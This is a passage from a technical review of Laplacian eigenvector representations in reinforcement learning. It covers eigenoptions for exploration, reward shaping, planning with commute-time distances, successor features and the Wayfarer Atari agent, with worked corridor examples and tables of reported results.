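Jagged eigenvectors also appeared in some neural networks, where linked nodes had very different vectors while nodes two links apart had similar ones. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace this to negative eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each link and 0 elsewhere. For a line of four nodes, the eigenvalues are 1.62, 0.62, −0.62 and −1.62, so the eigenvalues of the smoothest and most jagged eigenvectors have the same magnitude. The simple model cannot represent negative eigenvalues because it uses the same vectors for the current and the next node.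 Deeper networks and networks with separate vectors for the two roles can represent them.

Linking every node to itself usually removed the zigzags. On the line, this adds 1 to every eigenvalue, giving 2.62, 1.62, 0.38 and −0.62, so the most jagged eigenvector's eigenvalue is now much smaller in magnitude than those of the two smoothest. Including a word's own vector in the average over its neighbours has the same effect.

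## Evidence from exploration with eigenoptions

A researcher can also test a representation by letting an agent use it to choose actions. The earliest such tests concerned exploration, because an agent that moves at random keeps retracing its steps and takes a long time to reach distant states. *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Bellemare and Bowling, 2017) turned each eigenvector into a longer movement that the agent can choose as a single action.

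### From an eigenvector to an option

An option is a behaviour that lasts for several steps. It consists of the states where the agent may start it, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. "Walk left until you reach the wall" is an option in the corridor. When the option ends, the agent chooses again.

An eigenoption is an option whose policy maximises a reward computed from an eigenvector. For a move from s to s′, the reward is

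r(s, s′) = uᵢ(s′) − uᵢ(s)

This procedure doesn't use the environment's own reward. The agent also gets an extra action, "stop", which is worth zero. It stops wherever no other action has a positive value, and it can start the option in every other state. Since the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, the same procedure with −uᵢ gives a second option.

In the four-state corridor, an agent that follows u2 from state 4 receives rewards of 0.382, 0.541 and 0.382 as it moves left. In state 1, bumping into the wall gives a reward of zero and moving right gives -0.382, so the agent stops. If the sign of u2 is flipped, the agent walks to state 4 instead. The constant eigenvector u1 gives a reward of zero for every move, so it produces no option.

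When an eigenvector has more than one peak, the discount factor can affect where the agent stops. The values of u4 are 0.271, −0.653, 0.653 and −0.271. To get from state 1 to the peak at state 3, the agent first loses 0.924 and then gains 1.307. With γ = 0.9 the discounted return is 0.25, so the agent makes the trip. With γ = 0 it counts only the initial loss and stays in state 1.

Eigenoptions from smoother eigenvectors tend to run longer before they terminate. In an open 10 × 10 room, Machado, Bellemare and Bowling's fourth eigenoption terminated about twice as often as their second, which comes from a smoother eigenvector.

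An option uses only part of the information in its eigenvector. In the corridor, any function that falls from left to right gives the same two options as u2. The second eigenvectors computed earlier for the right-leaning policy all fall this way, as does a count of the cells to the right. Successful exploration is therefore a weak test of whether the eigenvector's values are accurate.

### Why a few options can make exploration worse

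The usual measure of exploration in this work is diffusion time, the average number of random decisions an agent needs to get from one state to another. An option counts as one decision however many steps it takes. Machado and colleagues computed diffusion time in the open room, an I-shaped maze and a four-room grid, adding eigenoptions in order of smoothness. Adding only the first few made exploration worse than a plain random walk, but larger sets made it much better.

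A corridor of ten states shows why. The table gives the average number of decisions with and without the two options from u2.

| How the agent chooses | To reach a given end | To reach a given middle state | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single moves only | 63 | 19 | 37 |
| Moves and options equally likely | 3.4 | 362 | 106 |
| An option 5% of the time | 22 | 24 | 23 |

When options are as likely as moves, they keep returning the agent to the ends, and the agent seldom makes enough single moves in a row to reach the middle. Options from later eigenvectors help because they stop in other places; u3, for example, is lowest in the middle. Choosing options less often also helps. Even if every option took the maximum of nine steps, the 23 decisions in the last row would amount to about 32 steps, fewer than the 37 of the plain random walk.

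Machado and colleagues also compared eigenoptions with two alternatives in the four-room grid. One was a set of options that lead to doorways, which many researchers had looked for because most long routes pass through doorways. These options raised the diffusion time because the agent kept moving between rooms without exploring their corners. The fifth eigenoption was the first to end at a doorway.

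The other alternative was a set of options leading to randomly chosen states. In most of 24 random orderings, these options raised the diffusion time by several orders of magnitude until the agent had an option for almost every state. This comparison shows that the destinations derived from the eigenvectors matter, since long movements alone did not help.

Eigenoptions also helped agents find reward. The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, and had to cross each environment from the bottom left corner to the top right. They used options only to gather experience, and they learned values for single moves. Agents did best with 64 eigenoptions, and in the four-room grid no run with 64 random options matched them. When the start and goal were moved, doorway options were competitive mainly for goals near a doorway.

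### Options from an estimated successor representation

These experiments used exact eigenvectors. In their paper on the deep successor representation (SR), Machado and colleagues instead estimated the SR from experience and took its eigenvectors. In a grid of rooms, an estimate from 100 episodes of 100 random steps was enough to cut the diffusion time considerably and speed up later learning. The learning curves don't include those 10,000 steps, which would be worthwhile only if the agent reused the options across several tasks.

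The same paper extended the method to pixel inputs. A network learned to predict the next image, and an extra branch predicted the discounted sum of the network's own future features. The researchers recorded this branch's output over 50,000 random steps and used the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix as rewards for learning options. They tested these options in Atari games, where no exact eigenvectors are available for comparison.

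### Whether a rotation matters

Rough estimates of the eigenvectors may be good enough, but rotation is a separate problem. Wang and colleagues (2021) compared options from two learned representations of GridRoom, a grid of 16 rooms. One was learned with the older graph drawing objective, which leaves the eigenvectors rotated, and the other with their weighted objective, which recovered the true eigenvectors almost exactly.

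They trained two options per output and measured how long each ran, averaged over all starting states. Options from the near-exact eigenvectors ran for varying lengths of time, while options from the rotated eigenvectors were all similarly short. They then let an agent choose at random among moves and options, with 50 runs from each starting state. With the near-exact options, the agent reached distant rooms in about as many steps as nearby ones. With the rotated options, distant rooms took many more steps, although the agent had 20 options instead of 18. The near-exact set was smaller because one of its outputs is constant and gives no options.

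The four-state corridor reproduces the difference in length. The table compares u2 and u3 with the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. Each entry is the average number of steps over both signs and all four starting states, counting zero where the option has already ended.

| Function | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| u2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| u3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (u2 + u3)/√2 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| (u3 − u2)/√2 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

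Rotation makes the options' trips more similar in length because each mixture contains some of the long wave and some of the short one. It also adds small peaks where a short-sighted agent stops. Wang and colleagues trained their options with γ = 0, which probably made the rotated options look worse than they would with a longer horizon. In the corridor, raising γ to 0.9 lengthens the mixtures' trips by two thirds but does not restore the variety in length.

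This is good evidence that eigenoptions need the individual eigenvectors. It does not show that the rotated network knew less about the rooms. If its outputs f₁ to f_d are orthonormal and span the right subspace, a researcher can undo the rotation by averaging this product over the agent's moves:

M_jk = ½ E[(fⱼ(s) − fⱼ(s′))(fₖ(s) − fₖ(s′))]

If the eigenvalues are distinct, the eigenvectors of this d × d matrix give the weights for recovering the individual Laplacian eigenvectors from the outputs. This calculation is trivial with ten outputs. The outputs together contained the same geometry, so the rotated options failed because the method used each output separately.

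### Covering options

Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time*, use only u2. Their aim is to reduce cover time, the expected number of steps a random walk needs to visit every state. For n states it is at most about

n² ln n/λ₂

so raising λ₂ lowers the limit. Their method finds the states where u2 is highest and lowest and adds an option in each direction between them. It then treats the pair as a new link in the graph, recomputes u2 and repeats.

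In the four-state corridor, the first new link joins states 1 and 4, which turns the corridor into a ring and raises λ₂ from 0.293 to 1. The next link cannot raise λ₂ further, because u2 and u3 now have the same eigenvalue. Jinnai and colleagues prove that the next link cannot raise λ₂ whenever there is such a tie, and that a covering option always raises it when there is no tie.

They computed the effect of eight options in a four-room grid.

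| Options | λ₂ | Expected cover time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.023 | 1,094.8 |
| Eigenoptions | 0.054 | 695.9 |
| Covering options | 0.065 | 672.0 |

The theory gives the direction of the effect but not its size. For a grid of about 100 states with λ₂ = 0.023, the limit is about two million steps. The comparison with eigenoptions also used a simplified version that the agent could start in only one state, whereas an agent can start an ordinary eigenoption in almost any state.

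In their study of temporal abstraction, Machado and colleagues tested ordinary eigenoptions and covering options with Q-learning agents on ten tasks in the four-room grid. Four eigenoptions were enough to speed up learning, and they never hurt it. Covering options did not help in any task, probably because the agent was seldom in the one state where it could start them. The agents considered options only on exploratory steps, 5% of the total, so the harm seen with a few equally likely options did not appear.

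Eigenoptions also worked well when the agent had to estimate the SR from experience, but covering options did not. They substantially raised the average diffusion time. The agent rarely used a new covering option, so its next estimate of the SR was much like the last, and the method kept finding similar options.

### Exploring and relearning the representation

An agent that has seen only one room cannot compute the eigenvectors of the whole environment. Machado and colleagues therefore describe a cycle in which the agent gathers experience, updates its representation, derives a reward from that representation, trains an option on the reward and uses the option to gather more experience. Their version of the cycle, called covering eigenoptions, adds one option per iteration and keeps all earlier data.

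The experiment used the four-room grid, with episodes of 100 steps that always began in the top right corner. The agent chose an option 5% of the time. Over 100 runs, it needed an average of 2,301 steps to visit every state, compared with 27,032 for a random walk.

This is the largest improvement in the study, but it is poor evidence for alignment with the Laplacian. The reward comes from the top eigenvector of the estimated SR, which in an exact SR would be constant and give no reward. The method works because the estimate is incomplete. Its entries start at zero and grow as the agent visits states, so the top eigenvector is large in familiar states and close to zero in unfamiliar ones. The researchers choose the eigenvector's sign so that the agent earns reward by moving towards states it has seldom visited. This reward is closer to a record of past visits than to u2, and it fades as the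 estimate improves.

*Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* (2023) extends the cycle to neural networks and defines its rewards using the Laplacian's eigenfunctions. It reports faster learning even when the time spent finding the options is included, so it is more relevant to whether the eigenvectors themselves are useful.

### When eigenoptions help or hinder learning

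In most of these experiments, agents used options to explore but did not learn how valuable each option was. In *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions*, Kotamreddy and Machado (2025) let agents learn those values too, so agents could choose options based on expected reward. Learning option values might also speed up credit assignment, the process of working out which earlier choices led to a reward, because an option can pass value from the goal to a distant state in one update instead of the many that single moves would need.

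Agents given exact eigenoptions in advance, six in a four-room grid and 24 in a nine-room grid, learned values for those options. Over 100 runs per setting, they learned faster in nearly every arrangement of start and goal than agents that used eigenoptions only to explore or agents that learned values for doorway options.

To separate credit assignment from exploration, Kotamreddy and Machado also trained agents that could take only single moves during training. The agents updated the options' values in the background but could use the options only in a test after each episode. Eigenoptions initially spread value faster than doorway options, but agents with eigenoptions sometimes kept taking roundabout routes for longer. An eigenoption may carry the agent past the goal, while a doorway option is often part of the shortest route.

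Results were less consistent when agents had to discover the options as they learned, adding one every 1,000 steps. Learning values for the options helped somewhat in the four-room grid. In the nine-room grid, the typical run improved slightly, but a few runs became much worse. In one of these, the agent came close to the goal early on but kept starting options that carried it away before it had made enough single moves to get there. The middle of the ten-state corridor is hard to reach for the same reason. Choosing an option because its value is wrong can waste dozens of steps, compared with one for a single move.

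With pixels as input and exact option policies, learning the options' values helped slightly in the nine-room grid and made no difference in the four-room grid. When networks also had to learn the option policies, there was little or no benefit in most arrangements. The main difficulty was deciding when an option should end. The exact rule compares each action's value with zero, but small errors in a network's estimates can give a value the wrong sign. Kotamreddy and Machado instead ended every option after ten steps, which sometimes left the agent walking into a wall or going in circles until the ten steps were up.

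### What the reward already contains

The comparisons with random destinations and rotated outputs show that the individual eigenvectors contain geometric information an agent can use. They provide much less evidence about what the agent represents, because the researcher supplied that information in the reward.

The policy an agent learns from an eigenvector may contain very little of the information in that eigenvector. To follow u2 in the corridor, the agent only has to go left in every state until it reaches the wall. The same rule works in a corridor of any length, so the agent need not represent the number of states or the distances between them.

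The agent's value estimates may contain much more, but only because the agent is trained on rewards made from the eigenvectors. With γ close to 1, the rewards along a route add up to the eigenvector's value at the end minus its value at the start. The values of states 1 to 4 for the leftward option are then 0, 0.382, 0.924 and 1.307, which is u2 with its sign flipped and a constant added. A network trained to predict these values would match u2 almost perfectly, but this would be trained-to-match alignment. To find out whether an agent had learned the geometry by itself, a researcher would have to examine its representation before giving it these rewards.

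## Evidence from reward shaping, planning and transfer

An eigenoption follows one eigenvector. Agents can also use the representation to measure their distance from a goal or to work out the value of a new reward. These uses combine several eigenvectors, so they depend on different properties of the representation than eigenoptions do.

### Rewarding an agent for getting closer

An agent that has to reach a goal usually receives a sparse reward, such as −1 for every step until it arrives. It then learns little until it reaches the goal by chance. Reward shaping gives it guidance along the way. The obvious guide is straight-line distance to the goal, but this can trap the agent behind a wall. Wu and colleagues used distance in their learned representation φ instead:

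r = −‖φ(s′) − φ(goal)‖

This reward changed too little near the goal, so they averaged it with the sparse one. They tested the mixture in three gridworlds, with 20 outputs and five seeds. In a single open room, both the learned distance and straight-line distance beat the sparse reward. In a two-room grid and a harder maze, the learned distance was clearly better than every alternative. It also performed best in 3D mazes, where the agent had to control a rolling point or a four-legged "ant" as well as navigate.

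Wu and colleagues measured agreement with the eigenvectors only in a separate four-room grid, so the shaping results don't show whether closer agreement helped. Rotating the representation could not have mattered, because rotation leaves distances unchanged.

Their training settings may also have helped. The penalty in their objective shortens the less smooth eigenvectors. For these gridworlds they set the target squared length to 0.05 and the penalty weight to 5, so the printed objective gives an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ a squared length of 0.05 − λ/10. They also used multi-step transitions, which raise the small eigenvalues. In an open 15 × 15 room, a full wave across the room would then count about half as much in squared distances as a half-wave. Commute-time distances also give smooth eigenvectors more weight, because they divide by the eigenvalues. The shaping reward may therefore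 have worked partly because the network learned eigenvectors of unequal length.

### One eigenvector against ten

Wang and colleagues asked which of their ten outputs mattered most for shaping. They rewarded agents for closeness to the goal in a single output i,

r = −(fᵢ(s′) − fᵢ(goal))²

and averaged success rates over goals spread across each environment. Agents learned faster with the smoother outputs, and the best single output clearly beat all ten together.

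The corridor suggests why. Suppose the goal is state 1. The table gives the squared distance to it from each of the other states.

| Distance based on | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u2 alone | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.71 |
| u3 alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| u2 and u3, unscaled | 1.15 | 1.85 | 1.71 |
| u2 and u3, scaled by eigenvalue | 1.5 | 3.9 | 5.8 |

With u2 alone, every step towards the goal is an improvement. Adding u3 at full strength makes state 3 look worse than state 4, so an agent loses reward by moving from state 4 to state 3, even though this takes it towards the goal. A far-sighted agent would make the move anyway. Scaling reduces the influence of u3 enough to restore the right order. Dropping the later eigenvectors and scaling them down therefore both fix the same problem.

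In an open room, unlike in a corridor, a single eigenvector cannot separate the goal from every other cell. All cells in the goal's column have the same value on the left-right wave, so the reward is the same in all of them. The comparison is also uneven, because Wang and colleagues squared the distance for single outputs but not for all ten. Squaring flattens the reward near the goal, which probably did not help the single outputs. Using one formula for both would have removed this uncertainty.

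This study did measure alignment in the same environments, and the networks with better shaping results also had far higher SimGT scores. Their better alignment helped because a designer could pick out a single output that was a smooth eigenvector, which wasn't possible in the rotated networks. The study compared only two training methods, so its results don't establish whether raising a score from 0.9 to 0.99, for example, would matter.

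### Planning with commute-time distances

A planning agent uses a learned model of its environment to predict where its actions will lead. Small errors accumulate, so long plans become unreliable. *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* introduces a planner called ALPS that breaks a long route into short stages. It works from recorded experience:

1. A network learns the smoothest eigenvectors and their eigenvalues with ALLO, and ALPS scales the eigenvectors so that squared distances approximate round-trip times.
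2. ALPS groups the recorded states into clusters by these distances and links two clusters if the recordings contain a move between them.
3. Given a goal, it finds the shortest route through the clusters.
4. To reach the next cluster, it simulates many action sequences, keeps those that stay closest to the cluster's centre, and generates variations on them. It takes the first action of the best plan and then plans again.

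A second network suggests starting actions by imitating the recordings.

The clearest test of the distances used three small mazes, with recordings from a random walk and images as observations. The agent planned only two steps ahead, with one cluster for the whole maze and no imitation, so it had to rely on the distance to navigate. The table compares its success rate with that of PcLast, a similar planner with a different learned space.

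| Maze | ALPS | PcLast, rerun | PcLast, as first published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 94% | 51% | 88% |
| Rooms | 92% | 30% | 69% |
| Spiral | 91% | 35% | 50% |

PcLast did much worse in the rerun than in its published results, but ALPS beat both. The spiral is the most informative case because its inner passages are close together in a straight line but far apart when travelling through them.

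The larger tests used OGBench, a benchmark of simulated robots that learn from recordings. The table compares some of the success rates with those of the best of six methods that do not plan with a model. "Stitch" recordings contain only short trips that the agent must join together, and "explore" recordings are very noisy.

| Task | ALPS | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze, stitch | 98% | 50% |
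| Ant, giant maze, stitch | 92% | 2% |
| Ant, large maze, explore | 90% | 10% |
| Humanoid, giant maze, stitch | 62% | 3% |
| Humanoid, medium maze, stitch | 68% | 88% |
| Point, maze with teleporters, stitch | 13% | 44% |
| Robot arm, two cubes | 2% | 40% |
| Robot arm, cube, button and drawer | 26% | 51% |

The eigenvectors explain only part of these impressive results in large mazes. On the ant's large maze with stitch recordings, success fell from 95% to 11% without the route through the clusters. The links in that route come directly from recorded moves, so the eigenvectors are needed only to group the states sensibly and guide the agent over short stretches.

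Symmetrisation causes problems with the teleporters. An agent that enters one reappears at a random exit, and one exit is a dead end. ALLO treats these jumps as two-way, so it places entrances and exits close together, and a plot of the clusters shows them all in one group. If the goal is near an exit, the agent heads for a teleporter and may never get out of the dead end. The severity varies, and ALPS still led by 48% to 34% on the ant's noisiest teleporter recordings.

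The cube tasks fail for a different reason. The Laplacian representation encodes the whole state, so two identical arm movements can be far apart in it if an unrelated cube is in a different place. The scaling may make this worse, because slow changes dominate commute-time distances. A cube's position changes slowly because the cube moves only when the arm moves it.

ALPS also needs many more eigenvectors than the shaping agents did. Using recordings of long trips, it reached the goal in the ant's large maze in 33% of attempts with two eigenvectors, 90% with eight and 94% with 48. In the giant maze, the rates were 0%, 28% and 76%. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding, because scaling makes the more jagged eigenvectors contribute less, so adding them does little harm.

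The ALPS paper checks the representation with maps of distances and clusters but doesn't score it against exact eigenvectors. The lack of a check on the eigenvalues is especially important because ALPS uses ALLO's estimates of them to scale every distance, and those estimates were sometimes wrong by a fifth or more even in gridworlds. ALPS's success suggests that planning can tolerate some error, but it doesn't show how much.

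### Predicting the value of new rewards

Successor features extend the successor representation from visits to features. Given features φ₁ to φₙ, the i-th successor feature is the expected discounted sum of φᵢ from now on:

ψᵢ(s) = E[φᵢ(s₀) + γφᵢ(s₁) + γ²φᵢ(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights wᵢ, then the value is the same weighted sum of the successor features. When the reward changes, the agent only has to find new weights.

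A network usually has to learn ψ, because ψ depends on the features of every state that may follow. In the corridor, a feature that is 1 in state 4 and 0 elsewhere has a different successor feature in every state, although the feature itself is 0 in three of them. When the features are eigenvectors, ψ can be computed directly because, as shown earlier, the discounted sum for an eigenvector is its current value times the constant 1/(1 − γλ). If the reward moves from state 4 to state 1, only the signs of the weights of u2 and u4 change.

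Côté-Gauthier and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough for a closed formula. If each feature's predicted value after one step is a weighted sum of the current features, then its predicted discounted sum over the future is too, with fixed weights. Rotated eigenvectors meet this condition, although each prediction then mixes several features. This use therefore needs the right subspace, but not the individual eigenvectors.

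The constants hold only for the policy behind the eigenvectors, here a uniform random walk. The agent instead takes, in each state, the action with the highest value under the random walk. This always reaches a single goal if moves are deterministic and values are exact, because the best action either reaches the goal or leads to a state whose value is at least 1/γ times as high, and values cannot grow like this forever. The guarantee fails when there are penalties. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues give the example of a mouse whose only way to some cheese is a narrow corridor between walls of lava. A random walker would probably step into the lava, so the corridor has a negative value and the mouse never enters it.

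They tested the method on their walled 12 × 12 grid, using 128 of the 336 eigenvectors over state-action pairs. The goal alternated between two places every 250,000 steps, for a million steps in all. Agents with eigenvector features came close to the maximum return early in the first task, and their return dipped only briefly each time the goal moved. Two comparison agents, DQN and one that learns its successor features, lost most of their return at each move.

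Côté-Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. One of their agents received pixels, but its network had already learned to output the exact eigenvectors for every cell. The other agent built its graph from its own moves but was told which cell it was in. The comparison agents had to learn everything from pixels. The result shows how much the eigenvectors help an agent that already has them.

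Agreement was therefore built into the features and not varied. The closest test of alignment is the earlier comparison, in which the agent did better with eigenvectors of the uniform walk than with those of its own average policy. Both sets were correct for their own policy, so the result favours one target over the other but is not evidence about accuracy.

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier compared many kinds of features for this purpose in 2023, using networks to learn the successor features. According to Côté-Gauthier and colleagues, Laplacian eigenfunctions came second overall. The forward-backward representation, which learns features and their long-run predictions together, came first. This ranking does not compare degrees of alignment.

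### Rewards outside the span

A small set of eigenvectors can express only smooth rewards. Chandrasekar and Machado (2026), in *The Laplacian Keyboard*, bound the resulting error. If v\* is the best achievable value function for the true reward r, and v\*ₖ the one for its approximation by k eigenvectors, then

largest error ≤ √(rᵀLr) / ((1 − γ)√λₖ)

The bound is loose. For the corridor with a reward in state 4, using u1 and u2 with γ = 0.9, it allows an error of 13, although no value can exceed 10. The actual error is 3.2, and the agent still acts optimally because the approximated reward is still highest in state 4.

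If the reward is in state 3, its approximation from u1 and u2 is (0.07, 0.18, 0.32, 0.43), which is highest in state 4. This is harmful because an agent that maximises the approximation walks past the goal and stays at the wall.

The Laplacian Keyboard lets the agent switch policies during a task. A network first learns, without task rewards, a good policy for every weighted sum of the eigenvectors. A second policy then learns from the real reward which weights to use, and picks new weights every few steps. In the corridor, switching between "go right" and "go left" at every step keeps the agent in state 3 half the time. No policy can do better, because the agent can stand still only at a wall.

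Chandrasekar and Machado tested this on three simulated robots with four tasks each. They first measured performance with one fixed set of weights, estimated from 10,000 samples labelled with rewards. With 50 eigenvectors, Cheetah scored 450, Quadruped 509 and Walker 582, averaged over three sets of recordings. The forward-backward representation scored 552, 470 and 584, and the difference was not significant in a sign test.

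The next table gives the fixed-weight scores on one set of recordings, with the average change after 200,000 steps of learning to switch.

| Eigenvectors | Cheetah | Quadruped | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 298 (+219%) | 588 (−8%) | 126 (+393%) |
| 10 | 577 (+15%) | 618 (+3%) | 353 (+447%) |
| 50 | 591 (0%) | 597 (+26%) | 588 (+72%) |

Switching helped most when there were too few eigenvectors to express the reward, as the theory predicts. But on another set of recordings, switching lowered Quadruped's scores by 41% with 50 eigenvectors. Chandrasekar and Machado mainly blame the fixed interval between switches.

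Using more eigenvectors did not always improve the score either. The Quadruped score was highest, at 676, with a single eigenvector. That eigenvector distinguishes standing upright from lying upside down, which matters in all four tasks. The geometry it captures is that of the robot's postures rather than of places on a map.

Chandrasekar and Machado report no alignment score for the robots, which have no exact eigenvectors to compare with. They did use exact eigenvectors in a four-room grid of 104 states, where the value error was lower for smoother rewards. Since the eigenvectors were exact, the remaining error came entirely from leaving some out.

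### Alignment scores and task performance

Of these studies, only the one by Wang and colleagues measured both alignment and performance for networks that differed in alignment. In their later work on commute-time distances, exact eigenvectors hardly improved reward shaping that used unscaled distances, so better alignment did not make up for the lack of scaling.

In the corridor, a closer match to the exact eigenvectors does not guarantee better reward shaping. The second eigenvector of the right-leaning policy has a cosine of only 0.72 with u2, yet shaping with it alone guides an agent correctly to any of the four states. Shaping with the exact u2 and u3 together, unscaled, misdirects an agent in state 4, even though they have a perfect score.

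A direct test would be simple in a gridworld. A researcher could save checkpoints of one network throughout training, score each against the exact eigenvectors, and run the same planner with each. Plotting planning success against SimGT, subspace distance and eigenvalue error would show which kind of agreement planning requires, and how much.

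## Games played from pixels, where no exact answer exists

An Atari game has too many possible states to list, because the console's 128 bytes of memory allow about 10³⁰⁸ combinations. Building the graph from recorded screens does not help, because an agent seldom sees the same screen twice. If no screen recurs, each episode is a line in which every screen connects only to the screens immediately before and after it. The exact eigenvectors of that line are the same cosine waves as the corridor's, regardless of the game or the agent's actions, so they give only the time since the episode began.

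A neural network can do better because it gives similar screens similar outputs. But those outputs then depend on which screens the network treats as similar as well as on the game's transitions, and no known matrix has eigenvectors that could be used to check them.

### An agent that learns eigenfunctions while it plays

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) introduced Wayfarer, an agent made of three neural networks. The representation network maps the screen to six numbers, which ALLO trains to approximate the six smoothest eigenfunctions. The skill network learns ten eigenoptions, one to raise and one to lower each output except the constant one. The main network learns from the game's score when to use these options and when to use one of the 18 joystick actions. All three train at the same time on a shared memory of the last million steps.

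An option ends with probability 0.2 at each step, so it lasts five steps on average. The agent records the option as its choice only on the first step and records ordinary joystick actions after that. The main network can therefore learn to reproduce a useful route with single actions, even if the option that found it later changes.

The options change because the representation keeps learning from new experience. Unfamiliar screens can produce very large outputs, so Lintunen and Machado compress the outputs with a logarithm and hold ALLO's penalty coefficient b at 0.5. Gomez and colleagues guarantee stability only for b above 2, and in their ablation the network reached the true eigenvectors only when b increased. A smaller, fixed b may still work, but Lintunen and Machado report no measurement that would show it.

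The target also changes as the agent's policy improves. *Online Laplacian-Based Representation Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmed, Bhargav and Ghasemi, 2025) proves that online learning converges for a related objective if policy drift is bounded, and finds that accuracy falls if it is not.

The representation network is also trained to predict the first action the agent took between two screens, which are about ten steps apart on average. Lintunen and Machado added this task to deal with timers and traffic.

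### The timer problem

Suppose the four-state corridor has a lamp on the wall that switches on or off with probability 0.05 at each step, regardless of what the agent does. There are now eight states. Because the lamp and the agent change independently, each eigenvector is a product of one for the corridor and one for the lamp, and their eigenvalues under P multiply. The four smoothest are:

| Function | Eigenvalue of P | Eigenvalue of L |
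|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Position (u2) | 0.707 | 0.293 |
| Position times lamp | 0.636 | 0.364 |

The smoothest informative eigenvector shows only whether the lamp is on. A network with two outputs could therefore match the exact eigenvectors perfectly and contain no information about the agent's position. Learning u2 instead would be far more useful for navigation, but it would lower the network's SimGT from 1 to 0.5.

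With five independent lamps, 25 eigenvectors would be smoother than u2, and the lamps alone would fill all five of Wayfarer's informative outputs. A 60-step countdown that restarts at zero has 14 eigenvectors smoother than u2 after symmetrisation, and the corridor would need more than 30 states for u2 to come before them. Anything that stays fixed throughout an episode is even worse. If each episode has one of six background colours, the graph splits into six disconnected parts, giving six eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, enough to fill all of Wayfarer's outputs.

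Eigenoptions built on functions like the lamp's eigenvector are useless because every action has the same expected reward, so there is no policy to learn.

Other kinds of predictive learning have a similar weakness. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022), Sobal and colleagues trained networks on images of a moving dot against background noise. Networks that predicted their own future representations located the dot well when the noise changed in every frame, but failed when it stayed fixed. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) found the same failure in two architectures that learn by distinguishing true successors from other images. It fixes this by taking the other images from the same recording, so that a fixed background no longer helps. This would not stop a network from relying on a countdown, which changes within a recording.

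Sobal and colleagues found that learning to predict the agent's action captured the dot's location in every condition, which supports Wayfarer's approach. Lintunen and Machado compared representations learned with and without the added task in Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road and can move only up or down. The smoothest informative eigenfunction responded to the two slowest cars without the task, but appeared to follow the player's vertical position when the task was added. The eigenfunction that appeared to follow the player is more useful, but it is probably less accurate when judged against the full graph, which includes the cars.

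The added task does not change ALLO's solution. An encoder large enough to represent both the cars and the player could minimise both losses while its smoothest eigenfunction still followed the cars. The improvement in Freeway therefore presumably comes from limited capacity or the way training proceeds, and might disappear in a larger network.

A representation trained to predict actions can also lose geometry. In *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) describe a ring of six states in which a network merges each state with the one opposite. The network can still predict every single-step action perfectly, because stepping forwards and stepping backwards lead to different merged states. The ring's two smoothest non-constant eigenvectors and its least smooth one have opposite signs in opposite states, so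 the merged representation loses all three.

Wayfarer predicts over several steps, as Lamb and colleagues recommend, but *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) shows that this can still fail. The method can need many more steps than Lamb and colleagues claimed, and no number is enough if the dynamics are periodic. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) notes that Lamb and colleagues' guarantee also requires a finite set of states, deterministic effects of actions and a preference for the smallest adequate encoder. The guarantee does not cover Wayfarer, because Wayfarer has no such preference and its games sometimes repeat the previous action at random.

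### Results on ten hard games

Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games on which progress has been slow. They did five runs of 200 million frames per game and used the same settings throughout. The table gives the median score over runs for seven of the games. Rainbow and IQN are established agents that, like Wayfarer, learn without a model and play one copy of the game at a time. DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and plays several copies in parallel.

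| Game | Wayfarer | DreamerV3 | Rainbow | IQN | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 5,108 | 2,524 | 0 | 0 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 40,468 | 39,990 | 100 | 172 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 1,625 | 0 | 0 | 692 | 1,188 |
| Pitfall! | −2.5 | −0.1 | 0 | −41 | 6,464 |
| Solaris | 1,870 | 5,859 | 2,111 | 1,867 | 12,327 |
| Beam Rider | 5,168 | 33,864 | 17,143 | 18,866 | 16,927 |
| Skiing | −29,730 | −29,924 | −14,734 | −16,085 | −4,337 |

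On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a human 1, Wayfarer's median over the ten games is 0.69, its interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) is 0.65 and its mean is 0.54. It scores higher than Rainbow and IQN, even though they played under somewhat easier conditions, without random repeats and with information about remaining lives. It is about level with DreamerV3. In Skiing, Wayfarer did much worse than a random agent, which scores −17,098.

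Lintunen and Machado measured what the options contributed by training a version without them, using three runs of 100 million frames per game. With options, the median score was 2.51 times as high, the interquartile mean 1.44 times and the mean 1.21 times. The median of ten games is the average of the middle two, which in the full-length runs are Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, and both require a lot of exploration. The factor of 2.51 may therefore reflect large gains in a few games rather than a typical gain. Removing the action-prediction task also lowered overall performance.

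This is strong evidence that options help, but weaker evidence that the eigenfunctions are the reason. Any set of ten longer movements might have improved on single actions. Lintunen and Machado did not test ten options trained on arbitrary functions of the screen, which would have been a good control.

*Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration*, an earlier paper by Klissarov and Machado, makes part of that comparison. Its method, deep covering eigenoptions, also learns eigenfunctions online from pixels but uses the options only on exploratory steps. The paper compares it with DIAYN, which trains its options to be distinguishable from one another. In a grid of nine rooms, DIAYN did no better than an agent without options, even though it had as much time to prepare its options as deep covering eigenoptions had. In two 3D navigation tasks, deep covering eigenoptions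 was the only method that consistently earned reward. At least in these environments, then, longer movements alone were not enough.

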